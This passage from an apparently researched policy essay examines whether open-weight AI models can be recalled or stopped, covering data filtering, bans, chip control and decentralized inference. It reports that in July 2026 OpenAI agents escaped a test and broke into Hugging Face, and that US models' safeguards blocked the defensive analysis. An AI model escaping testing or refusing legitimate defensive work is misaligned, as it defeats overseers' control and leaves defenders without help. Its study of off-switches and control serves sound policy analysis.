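The remaining methods are meant to make copies less dangerous once they spread. Tamper-resistant training, for example, is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to remove, but so far it has not worked well. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked such defences, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training. Resisting thousands of steps may not help much either, because an attacker might complete them in minutes for tens of dollars.

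Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more promising. If the data doesn't cover how to make biological weapons, an attacker has to train the model on the subject rather than just get it to answer. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this and found that filtering the data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with little loss of performance elsewhere. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

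But the results vary. Casper and colleagues report that another team found its filter did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general habits such as offensive language. Removing a model's knowledge of how to attack computer networks would probably also make it worse at defending them.

In the same line of research, filtering had kept a model from learning about biological threats, but the model could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. An expert may be better than a novice at finding the right paper, and the same could be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test with large models.

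If a developer filters the data once, every later copy of the model will lack the same knowledge, including copies the developer never hears about. But filtering does not make a model easier to stop. If a filtered model turned out to have some other dangerous ability, its developer still could not recall it. Of the argument's four premises, filtering weakens the first, since fewer models will need stopping, but leaves the third unchanged.

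### What people gain from open weights

Open release is also useful, so many people want it to continue despite these drawbacks. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The company tried to use leading US models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*, Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from China, to analyse and contain the attack.

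The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that they acknowledged real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, though Hugging Face's experience supports their point.

Cost is another reason. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase all use Chinese open-weight models, which SAN describes as 60 to 90 percent cheaper than American alternatives. Researchers also benefit. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the most advanced of its time.

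Some of these benefits exist because nobody can take the model back. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own machines keep access to the same version and do not depend on an outside company. A researcher can repeat an experiment two years later, and a clinic does not have to worry that a supplier will raise prices or retire the model. If a developer could stop every copy in an emergency, it could also stop the clinic's copy for a bad reason, or because a government told it to.

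### Would a ban still work?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that people exaggerate how hard it would be to enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that a US law can reach both the platforms where people get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that rent them servers to run the models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

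He is probably right about ordinary use. Most people who use open-weight models would not bother to search for an illegal file and set it up on their own machine. One order to a large platform, such as the one Nixon and colleagues studied, could affect a great deal of use. Solaiman and colleagues also think that removing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious actors' access. If the danger comes from large numbers of careless or mildly dishonest users, a ban could prevent most of the harm even if no copies were recalled.

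MacCarthy's argument is weaker for people who planned ahead. He says that bad actors would have to go to a hosting platform or a cloud company, but anyone who saved the file before the ban and owns enough hardware to run it would need neither. He compares a ban with laws against guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images. Such laws can greatly reduce a harmful activity, but none has eliminated it, and he expects a ban to push dangerous models underground. That result would be a success against mass-produced fraud, but it would not prevent harm that a single surviving copy is enough to cause.

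A platform would also have to look for altered versions of the original. Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 variant while others stayed up, which suggests that a single deletion is not enough. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies would be hard to reach and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

His main proposal, that governments test models before release, avoids much of this difficulty. If a model fails while its developer still has the only copy, governments can ban it without having to track down other copies.

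### How much risk does one more release add?

Many defenders of open release think the debate should be about marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open models. If a criminal could get the same help elsewhere, it makes little difference that nobody can recall the new model.

Microsoft's researchers made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Even if Microsoft had managed to delete every copy of WizardLM-2, it would have protected the public only from what its researchers had added, because people could still have downloaded Mixtral-8x22B and fine-tuned it themselves.

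Closed models are not perfectly safe either, which narrows the safety gap between them and open models. MacCarthy mentions that people can fine-tune a closed model to remove its safeguards, or copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the developer of a closed model can detect some of this and close the accounts involved.

Marginal risk is a sensible standard, but developers rarely measure it. An attacker can retrain an open model, so a useful test has to include versions that testers have deliberately made more dangerous. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release. For most others, any claim that the release adds little risk, or a lot, is partly a guess.

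Open release has clearly contributed to a serious harm. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety because the models are improving quickly.

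The standard can also mislead when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each raise an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus by one percentage point. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before may approve all ten, even though together they raise the chance by ten points. If the models were hosted, she could order companies to withdraw the last few once she noticed the total. She could not reverse a release of open weights, so she would need to consider the total before approving each one.

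## Whether control of chips makes up for the loss of the weights

A government that cannot recall released weights could still control the chips needed to run them. Everyone who downloads a model needs suitable hardware to run it, and chips can't be copied the way files can. For this reason, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing weights is not the same as spreading a model's abilities on a large scale. Running a model for many people takes specialised chips that usually sit in central clusters and cost more than most people or organisations can afford.

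Controlling chips is the strongest reply to the problem of released weights, because it accepts that the weights cannot be recalled. But even a model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on a few, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for governments to monitor.

The two claims are compatible, because Kryś and colleagues discuss running a model at scale and Barnett discusses running it at all. How far control of chips would help depends on how much hardware one copy needs and how much hardware is beyond anyone's control.

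### How much hardware one copy needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is

M = P × b / 8,

where M is the memory in bytes, P is the number of weights (developers usually call them parameters) and b is the number of bits that store each one. The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model with 1.05 trillion weights needs 1.05 trillion × 4 / 8 = 525 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, so this example is realistic.

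The machine also needs working memory for the intermediate results of each conversation, so a copy that barely fits in memory can handle only a few long conversations at once.

| Machine | Memory | Does a 4-bit copy fit? | Does an 8-bit copy fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | No | No |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest version of 2025 | 512 GB | No, it is 13 GB short | No |
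| Server with eight Nvidia H100s | 640 GB | Yes, with 115 GB to spare | No |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200s | 1,128 GB | Yes, with 603 GB to spare | Yes, with 78 GB to spare |
| Server with eight Nvidia B200s | 1,440 GB | Yes, with 915 GB to spare | Yes, with 390 GB to spare |

One server with eight AI chips is therefore enough for a model of this size. Such a server costs roughly $270,000, judging by the purchases of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per GPU. According to Kryś and colleagues, very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

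Few private individuals would spend $270,000 on a server, but a small company, a university department or a successful criminal gang could. The server's electricity use would not reveal it. Eight H100s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and if cooling and other equipment double that, the total is about 11 kilowatts, roughly what some home chargers for electric cars use.

The Mac Studio is much cheaper. The 512-gigabyte version cost about $9,500 in the United States when Apple introduced it in March 2025. It has slightly too little memory for the 4-bit copy, but storing each weight with 3 bits would cut the file to 394 gigabytes, though this would reduce quality further. The owner could also combine two machines. But the Mac would be slow, because a computer has to read many of the weights from memory for every token it produces. The Mac reads about 0.8 terabytes a second, while eight H200s together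 read about 38. The Mac could run the model for its owner, but not for a large number of customers.

### Where the chips are

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

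In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports figures from July that attribute 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, to a group of more than 60 large data centres. This implies a much larger world total of about 44 million, but some of those data centres were still under construction. The lower total is probably the better guide to the chips in use at the end of 2025, the date of most of the estimates below.

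Most of this hardware is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large clusters, found 75 percent of performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The American share may still be growing. A Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts it at 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026.

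China reportedly has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, which is more than its share of computing power because many of its chips are less powerful. The number of chips can matter more than their speed for running copies of a model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and limited its speed to comply with US export rules, but each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. A server with eight of them could comfortably hold the 4-bit copy. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many copies Chinese hardware could run.

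Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even leading AI developers depend on these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a cloud company could cut off their models, just as the developers could.

These figures support Kryś and colleagues. Five companies could end much of the world's use of a model, especially since the big cloud companies sell access to open-weight models themselves, but they could not end most people's ability to run it. If all five refused to run the model on any of their chips, 29 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would remain. That is 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using at the time. A government would also have to reach smaller cloud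 companies, Chinese companies, universities and many other owners, and Epoch's data does not fully break these down.

A cloud company also has to know which model its customers are running. This is easy if it sells access to the model through its own API, but harder if it rents out bare servers and customers load their own weights. Barnett describes two possible solutions. One is software or hardware that detects forbidden uses, and the other is a system that verifies that a chip runs only approved models. He says such tools still need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

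### Chips that are missing from the records

The best-studied gap in the records is smuggling to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has grown in response. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). This would be roughly 3 percent of the world's computing power and a third of China's.

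Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that had left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. The second was to estimate how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how many each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The methods are not fully independent, because some cases appear in both, but their rough agreement is reassuring.

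The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. In the biggest alleged scheme, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting hardware worth $2.5 billion. In another case, Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centres.

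Other records also suggest large flows. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

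Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to. The estimate shows how much hardware the US government has lost track of, so it mainly illustrates the limits of what one government could achieve alone. But it also shows that export controls backed by criminal penalties have not kept hundreds of thousands of expensive, traceable chips where they are legally allowed to be.

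Some smuggling is also small-scale. *Diversion and resale* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. One broker's order of 2,400 chips cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight chips for one server would cost $400,000. The black market makes running a large model more expensive, but not too expensive for anyone who could have bought a server legally.

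### What 1 percent of the world's chips could do

Suppose governments and companies gained control of 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be far better than they have managed so far. With a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1 percent would be 200,000. If these were all H100s, they would fill

200,000 / 8 = 25,000

eight-chip servers, each with room for one 4-bit copy of the 1.05-trillion-weight model. If they were newer chips with 2.3 times the speed, they would fill only about 11,000 servers, though each would do more work. With Liang's higher figures for the world's stock, 1 percent would be enough for 55,000 servers of H100s. The estimated 466,000 smuggled chips would fill about 58,000 servers, or between 26,000 and 136,000 across Epoch's range.

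In February 2025, the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had a capacity of 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. So 1 percent of the stock has as much computing power as that site had then.

The uncontrolled 1 percent is also a sizeable fraction of what a leading company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. OpenAI had around one billion users and spent roughly half its computing power on serving them, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The uncontrolled 1 percent would be 23 percent of that. At OpenAI's efficiency, it could serve 230 million people, and a single server of eight H100s could serve about 9,000.

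These numbers are only a rough guide. OpenAI answers many simple questions with smaller models, and it can move requests between data centres when one is busy. The owners of 25,000 separate servers would have to build such a system themselves. They would also have to attract customers without the authorities noticing. A public service with 230 million users would be easy to find, and a government could block its website or its payments.

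Hidden servers would be better suited to private work. A criminal group with ten of them could run a model day and night to write fraudulent messages or search for weaknesses in computer networks. Because the group would need no customers, its machines might never draw attention. It could do serious damage, but it could not match a large provider's output. A company defending those networks with 10,000 servers might find and repair most of the weaknesses first.

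Newer chips widen the gap between large providers and everyone else. H100-equivalents measure calculation speed, but a chip that runs AI agents also needs a lot of memory and fast connections to other chips. Epoch built an index of how many agent tasks a chip can handle at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, says that one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of eight H200s. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch calculates the index from chip specifications, and when it tested the index on the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the expected output. Still, if the uncontrolled 1 percent consisted mostly of older chips, it would probably have less than 1 percent of the world's capacity to run agents.

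Growth has the opposite effect. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will be nearly seven times as large in two years, and a government that still controlled 99 percent of it would have nearly seven times as much hardware outside its control. Barnett similarly argues that, for training, a large enough number of untracked chips could defeat a system of control even if most chips remain easy to track.

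### Smaller machines are catching up

All these calculations are for a model that needs a server. People can also run smaller models at home, and these keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU, costing less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag may be longer for real work, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. The estimate also predates the leading models of 2026, so the lag may have since changed.

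The growth of the largest models might seem to offset this, since the biggest open ones have outgrown home computers. In 2023, a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-70B took up 35 gigabytes, about one and a half times the memory of the best gaming GPU at the time. The 4-bit copy in the example here takes up 525 gigabytes, more than 16 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

But this protects people only from the newest abilities. Suppose a model with 1.05 trillion weights is the first that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a year later somebody publishes one with 50 billion weights that can do the same. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model needs 25 gigabytes and fits on a gaming GPU. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Models trained with less computing power usually have fewer weights too, so the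 same progress tends to let smaller machines run models with the same abilities.

A list of AI chips would be little help at that point. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's sales leaves out gaming GPUs, and the computers that millions of people have bought to play games would be much harder to control.

Some abilities may stay in data centres for longer because the model has to reason at great length or try many solutions. If a dangerous task took a thousand servers running for a month, one server would not be enough, even with a complete copy of the weights. Barnett mentions this possibility and notes that large clusters might already be under supervision. In that case, even if the weights were public, only people with access to a large cluster could use them fully.

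### When control of chips is enough

Control of chips works best against harm that grows with the number of running copies, such as fraud by bulk email. Concentrated hardware makes it easier to cut the number of copies from a million to 25,000, but not much easier to eliminate them all.

A regulator who relied on control of chips would also need the model to remain too large for ordinary computers. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against secret training, and governments could try something similar for running models. The limit would have to be below 525 gigabytes to exclude the 4-bit copy, which would put every server with eight H100s under supervision but not the largest Mac Studio. If people then compressed the model to 3 bits, the limit would have to fall below 394 gigabytes. It would have to fall again whenever a smaller model gained the same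 ability, and each reduction would bring more harmless owners under supervision.

Barnett also proposes fitting new chips with a mechanism that reports their location, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying their own hardware. This would make hidden servers rarer. But a hospital that runs an open model on its own server to keep patients' records private would lose some of its independence. A few companies that controlled nearly all the world's AI hardware would also have a great deal of power, and Kryś and colleagues list protection against such concentration among the possible benefits of decentralised AI.

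Chips wear out, which favours control in the long run. Epoch puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, whereas a file can last forever because its owner can always make a fresh copy. The most advanced chips also come from a small number of factories, so Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If governments tracked every new chip and prevented further smuggling, most of today's missing chips would be worn out or obsolete by the early 2030s. This would help only if the model still needed such chips by then.

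## Running a model across many people's computers

Counts of machines that can hold a whole model leave out most of the world's computers. A good gaming GPU, with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, cannot hold the 525-gigabyte example model. But many small machines can each load part of the weights and pass intermediate results to one another over the internet. Engineers call this decentralized inference if no central operator runs the network. If it worked well, controlling large servers would not be enough to stop a model, and no single person could switch it off.

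### Three arrangements that people confuse

Kryś and colleagues point out that policy discussions often confuse distributed and decentralised AI. They call a system distributed if one organisation runs it on computers in several places, and decentralised if it runs on computers that a community contributes, with no organisation in charge. They draw this distinction for training, but it applies equally well to inference. People also confuse both with the simpler case where many owners each run a complete model on their own machines.

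| Arrangement | What each owner runs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One company spreads a service over many data centres | Every copy | The company |
| Many people each run a whole model | One complete copy | Each owner, but only for that owner's copy |
| Decentralized inference | A few layers of a shared copy | No single person; each owner can only withdraw a machine |

The company can halt all its copies with one decision, even if they run in many countries. When strangers each run a whole model, a court could still order the owner of each copy to stop. Only decentralized inference has no operator who could obey such an order. A participant who was ordered to stop could disconnect her own machine, but the copy would continue as soon as another machine took over her part.

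Some networks run on machines that belong to thousands of volunteers but rely on a company to coordinate them. The company can stop such a network by no longer handing out work.

### How a request travels through the network

A language model's weights form a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The layers have to run in order, but they don't have to be on the same machine. Petals, a system that researchers first released in 2022, uses this to run a model over the internet. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe how it works:

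1. **The machines divide up the layers.** Each machine loads as many consecutive layers as its memory allows and becomes one stage in a chain. Several machines usually hold the same layers, so the network has spares.
2. **They find one another.** Each machine's software lists its layers and speed in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly. No central server has to hold the list.
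3. **Each token passes through every stage.** The user's software picks a fast chain of machines and sends the request to the first. The result passes from stage to stage until the last layer has run and the software can choose a token. The new token then goes through the whole chain again to produce the next one.
4. **Another machine replaces one that leaves.** The user's software keeps a record of what it sent to each stage. If a machine disappears, the software finds another with the same layers and uses the record to rebuild the lost intermediate results.

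A machine joining the network also needs the right piece of the model's weights. *Lattica* (2025) describes software that splits a model's files into chunks that machines can copy from each other. Another project, Mesh LLM, stores the pieces on Hugging Face, according to a talk summarised in Conffab's *What If You Never Needed an API Key Again?* Its machines therefore rely on a central website when they join, but they can run the model without it afterwards.

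Being able to replace a failed machine matters because a long answer gives the network many chances to fail. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small model split over four GPUs, giving each transfer between stages a 0.1 percent chance of failing. An answer of 1,024 tokens needs about 4,000 transfers, so on average four will fail. Software that restarted the answer after every failure slowed from 15.5 tokens a second to 0.48, while the Petals method slowed from 10.7 to 7.76.

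A system that runs a model across volunteers' computers can be designed to keep working when a volunteer turns off their computer without warning. The same design would work just as well if the police seized the computer.

### What Petals achieved

Borzunov and colleagues ran most of their tests on BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights. They measured how fast one user received an answer on different hardware.

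| Hardware | Connection | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three A100 GPUs in one server | Direct links inside the server | 2.46 |
| Three servers with one A100 each | 100 megabits a second, round trip under 5 milliseconds | 1.66 |
| Three servers with one A100 each | 100 megabits a second, round trip of 100 milliseconds | 1.23 |
| Twelve smaller simulated servers | 100 megabits a second, round trip under 5 milliseconds | 1.24 |
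| Twelve smaller simulated servers | 100 megabits a second, round trip of 100 milliseconds | 0.57 |
| Fourteen real machines in Europe and North America | 100 to 1,000 megabits a second | 0.83 |
| One GPU that fetches weights from ordinary memory as it needs them | None | 0.18 at best |

The fourteen real machines belonged to private individuals and university laboratories. Together they were a third as fast as the single server, but more than four times as fast as one GPU could be on its own, so pooling helped people who had only small machines.

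Longer delays cut the network's speed by about a quarter with three servers in the chain and by more than half with twelve. But reducing the connection speed from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second made almost no difference to one user of the three servers.

### Why each reply is slow

The time to produce one token is the sum of the computing time and the network delay at every stage:

t = (c₁ + n₁) + (c₂ + n₂) + … + (c_N + n_N),

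where N is the number of stages, c is the computing time at a stage and n is the time to send its result onward. The last n covers the return to the start of the chain. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, split n into two parts:

n = λ + V / W,

where λ is the time a signal takes to travel between two machines, V is the amount of data and W is the speed of the connection. For one user, V is tiny. Borzunov and colleagues give a figure of 24 kilobytes per token for a model the size of GPT-3, which takes about 2 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits a second. A faster connection can shorten only this part, so λ makes up most of the delay.

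Consider the 525-gigabyte model again. A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory could use 20 for weights and keep 4 for the conversation. The network would need 525 / 20 = 26.25 machines, so 27 in practice. If computing takes 5 milliseconds per machine and each hop takes 50, one token takes

27 × (0.005 + 0.050) = 1.485 seconds.

The user gets about 0.67 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer, roughly 300 words, takes ten minutes. The machines spend 91 percent of that time waiting for the network. Doubling the speed of the GPUs would therefore cut the response time by less than 5 percent.

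Suppose instead that two large machines hold the same model and the total computing time is unchanged. A token then takes 0.135 + 2 × 0.050 = 0.235 seconds, so the user gets 4.3 tokens a second, more than six times as many as before. Two of the largest Mac Studios would have enough memory and would cost about $19,000 at their 2025 launch price. Anyone who can afford them has little reason to rely on 26 strangers' computers.

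Decentralized inference therefore adds little to what a well-funded criminal group can already do with published weights. It matters more for people who own only ordinary computers, and it would matter more widely if governments restricted the sale of large machines.

Speculative decoding can speed up a reply by reducing the number of passes through the chain. A small model on the user's computer guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If each pass produced three tokens, the user in the 27-machine example would get about two tokens a second instead of 0.67, ignoring the extra work of checking. But each pass also carries more data. When Chen and colleagues tried speculative decoding with 32 requests at once, total output rose by 12.5 percent on a data-centre network but fell from 95 tokens a second to 75 on a network running at 250 megabits a second.

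### Why total output can still be high

A slow chain can serve many people at once. In its April 2025 post *Planetary-Scale Inference*, Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized AI, gives the relationship as

total output = B / step time,

where B is the number of requests the machines process together and the step time is how long one pass through the chain takes. A GPU spends much of each step reading weights from its memory. Once it has read them, it can use them for 32 requests almost as quickly as for one.

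The memory left over for conversations limits B. Prime Intellect calculates that Llama-2-13B, an older model, needs about 3.35 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The 27 machines in the example each have 4 gigabytes to spare, or 108 gigabytes in total, which is enough for 32 such conversations. Many newer models store conversations more compactly, so this is only a rough guide.

Serving 32 users also increases the data in each transfer. For a model with about 30 billion weights, Chen and colleagues measured 416 kilobytes per hop, which took 7 milliseconds to send at 500 megabits a second and 269 milliseconds at 20 megabits a second. At the faster speed, the 27-machine chain would take 27 × 0.062 = 1.67 seconds per step and produce 32 / 1.67 = 19 tokens a second in total, but each user would still get only 0.6. At the slower speed, the total would fall below four tokens a second.

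Nineteen tokens a second comes to about 1.6 million a day, enough for about 4,000 emails of 400 tokens each. Somebody chatting with the model would find it too slow, but somebody translating documents overnight or sending fraudulent messages in bulk might not notice the delay.

Engineers can raise total output further by splitting the requests into groups. While the results for one group travel to the next machine, the GPU works on another group. In a test by Chen and colleagues with three GPUs, this increased output by 39.5 percent when the connection speed was 20 megabits a second. It brought no benefit on the fastest connections, because the GPUs had little idle time to fill.

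### What newer systems have achieved

Chen and colleagues built BloomBee, a system that extends Petals. In their most realistic test, they connected GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada and ran LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023. BloomBee produced 108 tokens a second in total for 32 requests, or about 3.4 for each request. Petals produced 89 in total on the same hardware. They designed BloomBee for jobs that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents, and maximised total output rather than the speed of each reply.

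*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that chooses a new chain of machines for each request. It updates its shared directory every second or two, so requests move away from machines that are busy or have left. Choosing a chain takes less than 7 milliseconds, even with 256 GPUs. In tests with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Parallax handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as HexGen, an earlier system, and 1.58 times as many on average.

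These are real improvements, but neither test shows that volunteers can run one of the largest models. The machines that Tong and colleagues call volunteer nodes were seven gaming GPUs in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between machines. Home computers on different continents would do worse. Both models were also small enough for a 4-bit copy to fit on a single gaming GPU, so anyone who owned one could run either model without a network.

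Prime Intellect has tried something closer to the large-model case. In *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), it announced a public project to generate training data with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1 with hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone could contribute GPUs without asking permission, from a gaming card at home to a cluster in a data centre. The announcement describes a plan and gives no speeds, so it doesn't show how well the network performed.

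The project also had to deal with dishonest participants, who might return made-up numbers to collect a reward without doing the work. Prime Intellect's software checks the results and, if one is wrong, goes through the stages to find the first faulty machine. Borzunov and colleagues warn that outside machines process the user's data, a privacy risk that would put off a hospital or a bank.

Prime Intellect's network had some central control, because the company's software assigned GPUs to groups and gave them work. The company also uses ordinary hosting. According to the research firm Sacra, it named two outside companies, Parasail and Nebius, to serve its model INTELLECT-3 in November 2025.

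Efforts to make these networks faster may also make them easier to stop. Parallax is designed to use as few machines as possible in each chain and to keep them in the same region. BloomBee leaves out machines whose connections are too slow. Chen and colleagues also moved the memory for conversations off the GPUs, so that two GPUs could do the work of three. On connections of 20 megabits a second, this raised total output by 21.6 percent because the data made fewer hops. A network designed this way will depend on fewer, larger machines that are closer together, which a government could find and halt more easily than thousands of small ones.

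Volunteers could still contribute a great deal of hardware. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers and had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. If each GPU had 20 gigabytes of spare memory, together they could hold more than 10,000 copies of the 525-gigabyte model. Most gaming GPUs at the time had far less than 20 gigabytes, and protein simulations need much less communication between machines than running the model does. But the project shows that hundreds of thousands of people will lend their computers to a cause they like.

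### Independent servers already on the internet

The evidence is much better for people who run whole models on their own. In a study published in January 2026, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Normally only the owner's machine can reach Ollama, but some owners change a setting to open it to anyone on the internet.

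SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30 percent of them are in China. Each server runs its own models independently, so they are an example of many separate owners rather than decentralized inference.

The total overstates how many servers were running at once, since 36 percent of them appeared only once. About 23,000 stayed online and produced most of the observations. But the scan could not detect anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, so the number of people running models privately is probably much larger.

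Most of the servers ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72 percent of the quantized versions used 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up at most 7 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming GPU. The scan is therefore little help in estimating how many people could run a model that needs 525 gigabytes.

SentinelLABS rightly concludes that no central authority could turn off all these servers, but a few companies could shut down the 32 percent, or about 56,000, that were on the largest cloud platforms. Servers in people's homes would be harder to reach, and SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on how it classified them. Some owners may not know that strangers are using their machines.

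Plans for halting dangerous AI focus mostly on data centres. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing. They rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as low in readiness, their grade for technology that lacks working prototypes.

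### Does such a network have an off switch?

Kryś and colleagues use the word "shutdownability" for the ability to halt the training or use of an AI model. They think decentralised systems could weaken it, because a network of small machines might not need the large clusters that governments can control, and nobody would be obviously accountable. But they say no training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, and they treat a fully decentralised model as a future possibility.

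The number of machines a government would have to halt depends on how much memory the others have. Suppose 270 volunteers each provide 20 gigabytes for weights, enough for ten copies of the 525-gigabyte model. If the government halts 243 machines, the other 27 can still hold one copy between them, provided they can obtain any missing layers. If it halts one more, the remaining 26 have only 520 gigabytes and the model stops. The government would therefore have to halt about 90 percent of the machines. If each of the 270 people had a whole copy instead, the model would keep running until the last of them stopped.

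Nobody has tried to shut down a large decentralized AI network. Two older cases show what happened when governments acted against other networks that had no central operator.

#### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world, called miners, compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winners record transactions and earn new coins. In May 2021, China's government announced a crackdown on mining, and provinces began closing mines in the following weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate that China had about 44 percent of the world's mining power that May and almost none in July.

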